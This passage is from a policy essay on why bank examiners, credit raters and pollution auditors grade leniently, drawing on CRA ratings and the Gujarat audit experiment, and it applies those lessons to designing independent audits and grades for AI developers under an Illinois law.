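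Apart from the career motive, this describes an examiner who wants to avoid trouble rather than help the bank. Even an examiner who disliked bankers would face the same unpleasant meeting. One remedy for the fear of appeals would be to let community groups appeal against high ratings as easily as banks can appeal against low ones, so that examiners face pressure from both sides.

Heavy workloads could produce the same grades. A low rating needs more evidence than a high one because someone will probably challenge it, so an examiner with too many banks to visit may pass the doubtful ones. Examiners could also give these grades sincerely. Thomas describes the OCC's approach as "satisfactory until proven otherwise", and an examiner who followed it would pass banks on thin evidence without trying to please anyone. Thomas also mentions that banks may have learned how to pass the exam, whatever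 their lending is like.

In one of Thomas's cases, an examiner wanted to rate a small Illinois thrift (a savings institution) Outstanding. The banker argued for a Satisfactory, because "there's only one direction to go when you're on top," and won. The thrift did not want regulators to expect more of it than of its competitors. If examiners will lower a rating to suit a banker, they may also raise one, but Thomas does not report how often either happened.

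Thomas judged 91 of 147 ratings from the FDIC's Chicago region to be inflated, but found little inflation in its New York region, where examiners worked under the same rules. This gap is hard to explain by causes that affect all examiners equally. Differences in workload could explain part of it, as could local habits that new examiners learn from colleagues.

### The puzzle of the thrift regulator

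The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had a reputation for leniency. Its best-known failure was Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that a congressional investigation blamed the collapse largely on delayed corrective action, which resulted from inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. Yet the OTS gave more low ratings on community lending than any other agency.

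The table combines figures from Conti-Brown and Feinstein with those from Thomas, who regraded small banks examined in 1996. The last column includes half of the cases he called "likely" inflation.

| Agency | Low ratings, 1990 to 2021 | Ratings that Thomas judged inflated | Low ratings given, 1996 | Low ratings deserved, according to Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTS | 8.1% | 29.7% | 5% | 18% |
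| FDIC | 3.5% | 52.0% | 2% | 21% |
| OCC | 1.8% | 45.3% | 2% | 24% |
| Federal Reserve | 1.4% | 50.9% | 2% | 21% |

The first column exaggerates the difference because the agencies' figures cover different periods. The Federal Reserve's begin in 1995, after the peak in low ratings. The OTS's include the peak and end in 2011, before low ratings almost disappeared. Thomas's figures cover the same nine months for every agency, and the OTS still gave low ratings more than twice as often as the others.

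By Thomas's standards, thrifts deserved slightly fewer low ratings than banks did, so his figures don't support his suggestion that thrifts received lower ratings because they served poorer borrowers worse. The OTS gave a low rating to about 28 per cent of the thrifts that deserved one, while the other agencies gave one to between 8 and 10 per cent of the banks that did. The OTS's ratings also followed the lending figures more closely. The four ratios that Thomas used accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in its overall ratings, compared with 18 per cent at the Federal Reserve.

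The order of the agencies is the reverse of what their funding alone would predict. The OTS paid for its work with assessments on the institutions it supervised, so it had a reason to keep them happy. It may have done so in safety supervision, where leniency let thrifts take profitable risks, and had less reason to be generous about community lending. Congress may also have watched its CRA exams more closely after the savings and loan crisis. A third possibility is that thrifts specialise in home loans, for which examiners had good data, leaving less room for generous judgement. The closer match between ratings and ratios fits this last explanation best, but none of these studies tested it. Whichever is right, an agency can be lax on one subject and comparatively strict on another, so its general reputation is a poor guide to any particular grade.

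### Two examiners for the same bank

Agencies are hard to compare because each one examines different banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues avoided this problem by studying safety ratings at banks that federal and state examiners visited in turn. After a 1994 law, most state-chartered banks alternated between the two every 12 or 18 months. The timetable did not depend on a bank's condition, so neither group should have tended to visit when banks were in worse shape.

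Examiners gave each bank a confidential score from 1 to 5, where 1 is best. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade the same bank. State examiners also upgraded banks more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management quality, the part of the score that depends most on judgement. *Sumit Agarwal*, a press article on the website of one of the economists who studied the ratings, reports that the Federal Reserve made 76 per cent of the downgrades at the state banks it oversees, and the FDIC made 65 per cent at those it oversees.

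Federal examiners could have been too harsh, so this difference does not show who was right. The economists therefore looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks with much worse federal than state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble, and a gap one standard deviation larger than average raised that likelihood by 40 per cent. States with the most lenient examiners also had more bank failures. This is evidence that leniency delayed action, although the economists acknowledge that differences between states cannot establish cause and effect.

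They then tested three reasons for state leniency, which they called control, confusion and corruption. Control means that state examiners protect the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal examiners was about 50 per cent wider. Confusion means that examiners lack the skill or resources to spot problems. States were tougher when they spent a larger share of their budgets on training or had more experienced examiners, although these effects were smaller. The economists found no support for corruption, which they tested using convictions of public officials, rankings of state integrity and how regulators' budgets are set.

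The first two reasons would not count as capture in the usual sense. An examiner who goes easy on a bank to save local jobs helps the bank but wants nothing from it, and an examiner who misses a bad loan may not know there is a problem. Better independence rules would do little about either.

State regulators disputed the study, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the economists comments on an early version. *Sumit Agarwal* reports that the regulators objected to some of the data and complained that two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve and so had a stake in finding that federal examiners were better. The law fixed the timetable for visits, so the economists could not have chosen banks to suit the Federal Reserve. The conclusion about corruption is less secure, because it changed between versions. In the earlier *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca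 and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states.

### The revolving door

An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank might go easy on it. But a bank may prefer to hire an examiner who understands the rules well and has found other banks' mistakes, which would make strictness a better way to get the job. Thomas reports that critics could point to numerous examples of CRA examiners who became consultants to banks, but these examples don't show whether the examiners had been lenient first.

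Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used the CVs of former state examiners on a networking website to calculate how many had moved into finance. State examiners were tougher in states where more of them made this move, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the hope of a job made examiners lenient. When the share of examiners who moved was one standard deviation lower, state examiners were about 25 per cent more lenient relative to federal ones. Experienced examiners, who probably had the best prospects in finance, were also less lenient.

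The economists used the same figure to measure both the quality of a state's examiners and the pull of the revolving door. Good examiners may attract job offers and also be tempted to please future employers. If so, the result shows only that the effect of quality was larger than the effect of temptation. The figure is also an average for each state. A more direct test would follow individual examiners and check whether they had been generous to the bank that later hired them.

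Other evidence in the study is compatible with capture. State regulators charge banks fees in proportion to their assets, and they were about 30 per cent more lenient towards banks one standard deviation larger than average. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily move to another regulator, so the leniency may be unrelated to the fees.

### Shopping for a regulator or a rating

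A bank can choose its regulator, though not its examiner, by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues cite research by Rosen and Rezende suggesting that banks seek softer regulators by switching charters, merging or moving. JPMorgan Chase switched its main bank from a national charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010, though a switch can have many motives. Agarwal and colleagues also found that whether banks entered or relocated to a state was related to how lenient its examiners were. Conti-Brown and Feinstein warn that stricter CRA grading could push more banks to use such loopholes.

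Auditor shopping is easier when the firm hires its auditor directly. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them, and Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of the effect. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of bundles of debt. The staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than those who handled new business, and the difference between the two groups predicted later downgrades.

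In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This prevents an issuer from withholding the fee because it dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

### Gujarat's pollution audits

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when the firm no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

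The system had strict rules. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors must have been selling reports without taking all the measurements.

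The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

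In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged Δ over six water pollutants and three air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

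Late in the second year, engineers also made surprise measurements at plants under the old system. The results for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, show how auditors had been reporting.

| Particulate readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just under the legal limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants within the limit, while 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors who invented figures seem to have chosen ones low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. Under the new system, this share fell by 80 per cent.

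Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules had somebody else choose them, pay them and check their work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. This pattern arose because honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the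 limit.

The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new system received it at the same time. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher pay alone would let auditors keep the extra money without doing better audits, and repeat measurements alone would leave lenient auditors with the most customers. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits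 of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time if auditors began to collude with the people who checked them.

### Hiring an auditor for an AI developer

In Illinois, the audited company will choose and pay the auditor, which is the arrangement that Gujarat's experiment replaced. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes only part of the incentive to be lenient, because an auditor can still expect lenient reports to bring in more work, as Gujarat's auditors could.

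Suppose an auditor earns a profit *m* each year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for *n* more years. If a critical report gives the developer a reason to drop the auditor, with probability *d*, the report costs the auditor *d* × *n* × *m*. A dishonest report costs the auditor *L* if somebody exposes it, which happens with probability *c*. Ignoring professional pride, the auditor has reason to be honest when

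*c* × *L* ≥ *d* × *n* × *m*.

If an audit contract earns $1 million profit a year and would otherwise run for five more years, a critical report that carries a 50 per cent chance of dismissal costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the loss from exposure would have to be at least $50 million to keep the auditor honest. Independent checks that raised the chance to 20 per cent would reduce that figure to $12.5 million. If the developer had no say in who audited it, *d* would be zero, and even a small risk of exposure would be enough.

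These numbers are invented. A reputation for honesty can be worth more than one client, because a developer that wants to reassure investors has little use for an auditor nobody believes. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with only a few large audit firms, but say recent American history suggests it isn't enough without oversight. AI auditors would also have very few clients. There are perhaps a dozen large developers, and an auditor with three of them would lose a third of its clients by offending one.

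A developer can also shop for a favourable auditor before signing a contract. Because Illinois leaves "substantially complied" undefined, a developer with a doubtful record could ask several auditors how they would interpret the phrase and hire one who reads it generously. If each auditor independently had a 30 per cent chance of favouring the generous interpretation, the developer would have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one who did by asking three auditors, and an 83 per cent chance by asking five. This could happen even if every auditor gave an honest opinion.

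Disclosing conflicts of interest in an audit report helps readers discount a doubtful conclusion, but conflicts that don't involve money may be harder to judge. For example, the auditor may have designed some of the safety tests that the developer uses, and would then be checking its own work. American law restricts which other services financial auditors and credit rating agencies can sell to the firms they assess. Illinois's ban on financial interests might cover consulting contracts, or only shares and loans, depending on how the state interprets it.

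Evaluators who test models voluntarily depend on developers for early access to models, technical help and permission to publish. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may hold back a harsh finding for fear of losing access to the next model. The British AI Security Institute has published unflattering results, but it has government backing, and a developer that shut it out would attract attention. A small non-profit has less protection. In Illinois, the auditor's legal right to documents should reduce this pressure during the audit, but not when the contract comes up for renewal.

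The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to strengthen evaluators' position with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared standard can make it harder for developers to shop for an evaluator with looser terms. If one evaluator insists on the freedom to publish, a developer can hire another, but it has fewer alternatives if they all insist. The standard works only as long as most credible evaluators follow it and readers give less weight to evaluations that don't meet it. Developers can also still choose to have no voluntary evaluation at all.

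Auditors' careers and their familiarity with the people they audit may be harder to regulate than how they are paid. The people best able to judge a developer's safety tests have often worked for a developer or could earn far more by joining one. Many also know each other and share assumptions about which risks matter. An auditor might accept a weak test because everyone in the field uses it, just as a bank examiner might sincerely believe that a weak bank is satisfactory.

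### Choosing and paying on the developer's behalf

Illinois could instead keep a list of approved auditors and assign one to each developer, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Developers would probably ask for a right to refuse, since the auditor will see their most valuable secrets and might have ties to a competitor. If two of six approved auditors are lenient, a developer that chooses freely can always get a lenient one, while a random draw gives it one a third of the time. Letting the developer first reject one strict auditor raises that chance to 40 per cent, and letting it reject three raises it to 67 per cent. The state could limit the number of refusals and require a reason for each.

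Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for auditors, but the result would still depend on which auditor was assigned. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied safety ratings at American banks whose examiners rotate. It estimated that a healthy bank that would otherwise get a 2 has a 4.2 per cent chance at each exam of getting an unsatisfactory 3 or worse because of who examines it. Another 5 per cent of such banks get a 1 and receive less supervision than they should. Examiners gave about half the total weight to management quality, the most subjective part, and differed in how they weighed even the objective parts.

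Examiners predicted which banks would run into trouble better than a simple formula did, but moderate limits on their discretion made their ratings more informative. An Illinois regulator could set similar limits by publishing examples of what does and does not count as substantial compliance. Those examples would give Larkmoor's auditor guidance on whether one late test in four was too many.

Under pooled fees, developers would pay into a fund that pays the auditors. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy. It did show that the fee has to cover the cost of real work, since auditors there had been charging less. A levy on AI developers could rise with revenue, but the body that collects it should not lose income when a developer leaves for another regulator. Otherwise that body would have a financial reason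 to be lenient, as auditors do when the developers they audit pay them. If Illinois accepted softer federal rules in place of its own, developers would have a choice of regulator similar to the one banks have.

Repeat checks may be easier for AI developers than for factories, because test logs remain available after an audit, whereas smoke disperses. A second team could rerun a sample of safety tests and compare the results with the auditor's. With twelve developers, checking 20 per cent of audits would mean only two or three a year, so checking part of every audit would make more sense. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder, because a rerun can show whether an auditor counted the late tests correctly, but no instrument measures whether the developer substantially complied.

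### Changing auditors, and keeping the good ones

Rotation forces a firm to change auditors after a fixed time, which limits familiarity between them. It does little to stop a firm from shopping for lenient auditors if the firm chooses each replacement. Gujarat had limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant, but they still invented readings. In 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, supported compulsory rotation for auditors of public companies, but Congress did not adopt it.

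Rotation can also weaken supervision on average. Before the 1994 law, federal and state examiners each examined many state-chartered banks every year. When they began to alternate, these banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed, and their capital cushions shrank slightly. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues interpret this as a loss of strictness. But the alternation also let them discover how much the two groups of examiners differed. If several auditors examined the same AI developer in turn, outsiders could compare their reports in a similar way, provided the developer had not changed too much between audits.

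An auditor new to a developer needs time to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning is slow. A single three-year term that the developer could neither end nor renew would give the auditor enough time and remove the hope of renewal. But if developers still chose their own auditors at the start of each term, a lenient report on Larkmoor could win the auditor a contract with a competitor.

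Cooling-off periods would stop people from auditing a company soon after working there, or from joining it soon after auditing it. The strongest objection is that too few people have the necessary expertise. Suppose that 60 people in the country could do the work, and that twelve audits a year each occupy eight of them for three months. The audits would take up 40 per cent of their time. Excluding everyone who had worked for any developer in the past two years might halve the pool, and the remaining 30 people would have to spend 80 per cent of their time on audits, leaving little for other work such as testing models before release.

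Evidence from banking supports this objection. State examiners were more lenient where they had less training and experience, and where fewer of them went on to jobs in finance. A long ban on working for developers might discourage the most capable people from becoming auditors, and auditors who cannot recognise a weak safety test will pass it even if they are independent.

A narrower rule could bar former Larkmoor employees from auditing Larkmoor for two years but let them audit the other eleven developers, which would hardly shrink the pool of auditors. They could also take a job at any developer except the last one they had audited. Larkmoor's auditors would still have friends in the industry, but they would not be judging the work of a recent colleague or a likely next employer.

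## Designing a grade that stays informative

The form in which an auditor reports a finding affects how much readers can learn from it, even if the auditor is honest and competent. Legislators can tell auditors to measure firms against a fixed standard or against each other. They can also choose how many grades there are, what happens to a firm that gets a bad one, and how far numbers replace the auditor's judgement.

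### Grading banks on a curve

Conti-Brown and Feinstein want bank regulators to grade on a curve. Examiners would place a third of banks in each of three groups, called below average, average and above average. They could then label the worst banks in the bottom group Substantial Noncompliance and the best in the top group Outstanding. About 1,370 of the country's roughly 4,100 banks would be below average.

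The case for the curve starts from the condition of poorer communities. In the mid-2010s, 54 per cent of African Americans either had no bank account or had used payday lenders and similar services in the past year. The poorest Americans' share of national wealth fell from 7 per cent in 1983 to 4 per cent in 2016. Conti-Brown and Feinstein do not believe that 96 per cent of banks can be serving these communities well. The figures show a serious problem, but wages and house prices also affect wealth, so they do not show how many banks are at fault. Conti-Brown and Feinstein also concede in a footnote that poorer Americans might be much worse off without the CRA.

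Conti-Brown and Feinstein also argue that banks will try harder only if they believe they could get a low rating. A quota makes low ratings possible, because an examiner who dislikes conflict can no longer pass every bank. It also makes banks compete, since a bank whose rivals improve must improve too or fall in the ranking. On a fixed scale, people may stop working harder once they are sure of their grade. Conti-Brown and Feinstein cite a 2002 study by Gerald Oettinger, who found that students' results in an economics course clustered just above the cutoff for each grade.

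A quota limits how many banks an examiner can favour but not which ones, so a large bank with good lawyers might still persuade examiners to put a smaller bank in the bottom third.

Companies such as General Electric have ranked their staff in this way, and critics say it damages morale and discourages teamwork. Conti-Brown and Feinstein reply that fierce competition to lend in poorer areas would be welcome, that teamwork between rival banks can be illegal collusion, and that examiners need not worry about bankers' morale. These are good answers for banks. They are less convincing on the complaint that it is arbitrary to fail some students when the whole class has mastered the material. They say "below average" describes a bank's position without judging it. But they also want low grades to hold back banks' expansion, and they suggest that only banks at or above the median should be allowed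 to join groups that sell other financial services. A bank that fully met its community's needs could then lose business because other banks did even better. Bowman, who voted against the 2023 rule, objected to comparing banks that have different business models and products.

Conti-Brown and Feinstein accept that a curve on its own would push more banks to use loopholes. They would therefore redraw assessment areas, stop banks from escaping the law by changing their charters, and extend it to credit unions and non-bank lenders. They would also let banks trade CRA credits, so that a bank with a low grade could buy the surplus of one that had lent more than it needed to.

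### Five AI developers and one forced failure

Suppose a law made auditors fail the worst of five AI developers every year. Suppose also that auditors could score each developer's safety out of 100, and that any developer scoring 70 or more really was safe.

| Developer | Score in a year when all are safe | Score in a year when none is safe | Result in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | Pass |
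| B | 93 | 55 | Pass |
| C | 92 | 45 | Pass |
| D | 91 | 35 | Pass |
| E | 90 | 20 | Fail |

The public sees four passes and one failure each year, although developer E fails with a score of 90 and developer D passes a year later with 35. In the good year, the wrong company may fail. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, a repeat audit would put E ahead of D about 36 per cent of the time.

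The quota works badly here because the group is so small. If each developer independently had a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, failing one of the five would be right on average, but exactly one would be unsafe in only 41 per cent of years. None would be unsafe in 33 per cent of years, so a safe company would fail, and two or more would be unsafe in 26 per cent, so at least one unsafe company would pass. With 4,100 banks and the same 20 per cent chance, the number of bad banks would stay within about 50 of 820 in 95 per cent of years. A quota would therefore fit banks much better if regulators knew the right share to fail, but nobody knows that share.

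If an audit fails only the lowest-scoring company, one very weak company can also protect all the others. Under that rule, Mistral's result in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades would have let DeepSeek pass despite its own F, and the companies above DeepSeek would have had little risk of failing.

The argument for competition is also weaker for AI developers than for banks. The public benefits when one developer warns another about a new way to get past safeguards, or shares a better safety test. Under a quota, a developer that helped a rival would raise its own chance of failing.

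Auditors could still publish comparisons without requiring that some company fail. Nobody has settled how safe is safe enough, and an auditor may be more confident in judging which of two companies protects its models better than in judging that either protects them well. However, several auditors would probably divide the dozen or so large developers among themselves, so no single auditor would have seen every company in the ranking.

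### Fine and coarse grades

Conti-Brown and Feinstein considered giving every bank a percentile, the most detailed ranking possible, but preferred five categories. Percentiles would take examiners much more time to assign, and if they were inaccurate, they would mislead the public and a court might strike them down as arbitrary.

Coarse grades can also make firms work harder. Conti-Brown and Feinstein adapt an example from Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos's *Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, . . . Or A, B, C?* (2010). Two Chicago banks each want a better CRA result than the other. South Side Bank starts ahead because it has more branches in poorer neighbourhoods.

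| | South Side Bank | North Side Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Score with little effort | 80 to 89 | 60 to 69 |
| Score with much effort | 90 to 100 | 70 to 79 |

If examiners publish exact scores, South Side wins whatever either bank does, so neither makes an effort. If they instead publish only "outstanding" for scores above 95 and "above average" for scores from 67 to 95, North Side can be sure of "above average" by working hard. That ties it with South Side unless South Side is rated "outstanding", so South Side has to work hard to have a chance of winning.

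Suppose each bank values a win at 1, a tie at 0 and a loss at −1, and every score within a range is equally likely. If its rival works hard, South Side gains about 0.45 by doing the same, and North Side gains about 0.38. Each will work hard if its gain exceeds the burden of the effort. With exact scores, neither gains anything from working hard.

The result depends on where the lines fall, as Conti-Brown and Feinstein acknowledge. If "above average" began at 60, North Side would get it without trying. The example also assumes that banks care only about beating each other and that their scores never overlap. A third bank scoring about 65 would give North Side a reason to work even with exact scores. A coarse scale also removes the incentive to work for banks far from a line, such as those in the middle of the wide Satisfactory range.

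Coarse grades may also benefit the grader more than the reader. In a 1999 paper, *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, the economist Alessandro Lizzeri analysed firms that pay to have their quality certified. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and only the sellers know the value. A certifier that reveals each product's exact value earns the most by charging 50. Half the sellers pay, so it earns an average of 25 per seller. If it reveals only that a product is certified, and buyers assume that uncertified products are worthless, every seller will pay 50 and the certifier earns twice as much. Buyers pay the average value and learn nothing. Competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure.

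This danger is greatest where developers choose whether to buy a certificate. The Illinois audit is compulsory, and the Act sets out what auditors must report. But if every developer's report concluded "substantially complied", a reader who saw only that phrase would be in much the same position as Lizzeri's buyers.

A very fine scale has the opposite fault, because it makes random differences look real. Auditors can deal with this by publishing a margin of error with each score. A coarse scale does not remove the error, since a tiny change in score can move a company into a different grade, as happened to OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's index.

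Auditors can also publish a separate score for each part of the work. The 2023 rule would have moved bank ratings closer to this. According to NCRC, a bank rated Satisfactory overall would have received a public score between 4.5 and 8.5, so outsiders could have seen which banks had barely passed.

Component scores suit AI developers. Suppose Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, scores 9 out of 10 on testing, 9 on governance, 9 on handling incidents and 1 on protecting its models from theft, while a rival scores 7 on all four. Both average 7, but a government worried about theft should treat them very differently. There are only a dozen developers, so readers can take in every component score. A low security score might help thieves choose a target, so an auditor could give it to officials at once and publish it after the company has fixed the weakness.

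Legislators can also set a minimum for each component, so that strength in one area cannot make up for a dangerous weakness in another. Under the 2023 rule, a bank that failed the test of its ordinary lending would have failed overall, however well it did on everything else.

### What a bad grade costs

A penalty deters a firm only if the grader is willing to give the low grade that triggers it. In 1989 a regulator for the first time refused a bank merger because of a poor Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) record. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision when it adopted the 2023 rule, cited the refusal as proof that poor performance could have serious consequences. The share of low ratings then rose to more than 11 per cent in 1990 and 1991, although it should have fallen if examiners grow more reluctant as the stakes rise. But examiners were also under attack in Congress,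 and that pressure may have outweighed any reluctance.

Examiners may be reluctant to give low ratings even when they are neither weak nor captured. Bowman warned that more low ratings would block mergers and could significantly harm some communities and perhaps the wider economy. An examiner who shared her view might pass a doubtful bank out of concern for its customers.

A simple model shows how reluctance can defeat a harsh penalty. Let *C* be the cost of a bad grade to the firm, and let the chance that an examiner gives a deserved one fall as the cost rises:

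*q* = 1 − *C*/40.

The firm's expected loss is then *q* × *C*. It is 7.5 at a cost of 10, peaks at 10 when the cost is 20, and falls back to 7.5 at a cost of 30. At a cost of 40 it is zero, because no examiner gives the grade. The numbers are invented, but the loss will peak somewhere whenever examiners become reluctant fast enough as the cost rises.

Graduated penalties reduce the problem by reserving the harshest for the worst conduct. The table compares a single penalty of 30 with penalties of 5, 15 and 30, using the same formula.

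| Lapse | What the firm gains from it | Expected loss, single penalty | Expected loss, graduated penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 8 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Large | 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The single penalty deters only small lapses, while the graduated one deters small and medium ones. Neither deters large lapses. To deter those, examiners would have to impose the penalty of 30 at least two times in three. They may well do so, because it is easier to impose a severe penalty for a serious lapse, which the formula doesn't account for.

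For an AI developer, the mildest step might be publishing a plan to correct a fault. A repeated fault might lead to a second audit within six months. After a serious deviation, the state might have to approve the company's next release, and only the most serious deviations would stop a release altogether. Illinois has fines that depend on severity but no such steps.

Conti-Brown and Feinstein want regulators to publish how each CRA grade would affect each type of application. Congress and the press would then notice if a regulator kept approving mergers by low-rated banks. If consequences were published, an auditor also wouldn't have to choose the penalty. Larkmoor's auditor could record that staff had tested one in four models too late and leave the penalty to officials. But the auditor would know which penalty each finding would bring, so the penalties would work best with findings that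 leave little room for interpretation, such as a count of late tests.

### Replacing adjectives with numbers

With the 2023 Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) rule, regulators tried to replace words such as "adequate" with numbers. For a large bank, the test of ordinary lending would have counted for 40 per cent of the rating, according to Orrick's *The Community Reinvestment Act* (2023). Examiners would first have checked whether the bank's total loans in each area, relative to its deposits, were at least 30 per cent of the local average for other lenders. A bank that fell below this without a good reason would have received a low rating on the test.

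Examiners would then have compared the bank's share of loans with other lenders' share in the same area, separately for low-income borrowers, moderate-income borrowers, low-income neighbourhoods and moderate-income neighbourhoods. NCRC explains that a bank needed about 80 per cent of its competitors' share to earn a Low Satisfactory and 115 per cent to earn an Outstanding. The rule also had a second benchmark, based on the local population.

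Alder County, the hypothetical bank, made 24 per cent of its mortgages to low- and moderate-income borrowers, combined here for simplicity, while its competitors made 27 per cent. Its share was 89 per cent of theirs, so it would have passed without anyone having to choose between "adequate" and "poor". It would have failed with a share below 21.6 per cent and needed about 31 per cent for an Outstanding.

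These benchmarks compare banks with each other but do not grade them on a curve. If every bank in a town made the same share of its loans to poorer borrowers, they would all reach 100 per cent of the benchmark and pass. The method still has a weakness of grading on a curve, because the banks would also reach 100 per cent if they all halved that share.

A grade gives a bank poor guidance about what to do if the bank cannot predict it. Bowman objected that banks could not know in advance what the two benchmarks would be or which one would apply to them. If Alder County's competitors raised their share from 27 to 31 per cent, its own 24 per cent would fall from 89 to 77 per cent of theirs, and it would fail without having changed anything. According to ABA Banking Journal, Travis Hill, then vice chairman of the FDIC, argued that the methods were so complex that a bank would struggle to tell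 whether its actions would earn it a good result.

Supporters answered that banks had even less idea what "adequate" meant. Barr said public benchmarks would bring clarity and consistency. The industry newsletter on JD Supra, though hostile to the rule, also complained that regulators had never announced the standards they had applied since 1995. NCRC expected tougher grading to increase lending. It cited Federal Reserve economists who found that the CRA had raised home lending in poorer neighbourhoods by 10 to 20 per cent even though only 2 per cent of banks failed.

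The agencies estimated that about 9 per cent of banks would have failed the retail lending test, but the failure rate varied widely by place. It was similar to the overall figure in areas where banks had branches, 22.4 per cent in the new assessment areas the rule created where a large bank had no branch but made many loans, and about 29 per cent in the remaining places where banks lent. JD Supra's newsletter argues that it is unfair to compare a distant lender that made one or two loans in a city with banks that have branches there. This is a reasonable objection to the benchmark. But the estimates also assume that no bank would have changed its lending, and the rule was meant to make banks lend more.

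Officials still had to use judgement to decide that 80 per cent was enough to pass, and they eased the thresholds between the proposal and the final rule to make good scores more achievable, according to JD Supra. But they made these decisions once, in public, for every bank, so an angry banker could not persuade an individual examiner to lower a threshold.

Firms can also stay just below a numeric threshold to avoid its consequences. A large bank would have gained a new assessment area wherever it made more than 150 mortgages or 400 small-business loans in each of two years. Bowman expected some banks to stop lending just short of such limits, much as banks had once kept their assets below $250 million.

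Examiners still used judgement in other parts of the exam. The agencies had a ratio for community development finance but too little past data to set thresholds. NCRC criticised them for this, and for a part of another test that could raise a bank's rating but never lower it. A formula cannot replace the examiner's judgement when nobody knows what a good number is.

### The lawsuit and the 2026 proposal

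The Federal Reserve's board approved the rule six to one, and the FDIC's board approved it three to two. Trade associations sued in Texas in February 2024, and on 29 March the court blocked the rule, days before it was due to take effect. According to the OCC, the court found that the agencies had probably exceeded their authority. Congress had told them to assess how a bank serves its "entire community", which the judge read as the area around its offices, not everywhere it lends. The court's reasoning concerned which areas examiners could assess, not whether they could grade with numbers.

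No examiner has used the rule since. In July 2026 the OCC and FDIC dropped their appeal, and at the end of that month they asked the Texas court to cancel the rule for the banks they supervise. The judgment they proposed would also prevent both agencies from ever again basing a rule on lending far from a bank's branches or on its deposit accounts. According to Orrick (2026), the case would continue against the Federal Reserve, which has said the case will become moot once it replaces the rule itself. As of December 2026, examiners still use the 1995 rules and their adjectives.

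The lawsuit is part of a longer pattern of rule changes. The OCC adopted a new CRA rule in 2020, withdrew it in 2021, joined the 2023 rule and proposed another in 2026. Officials can change a numerical standard as quickly as they can write one, and when they do, ratings from different years become hard to compare.

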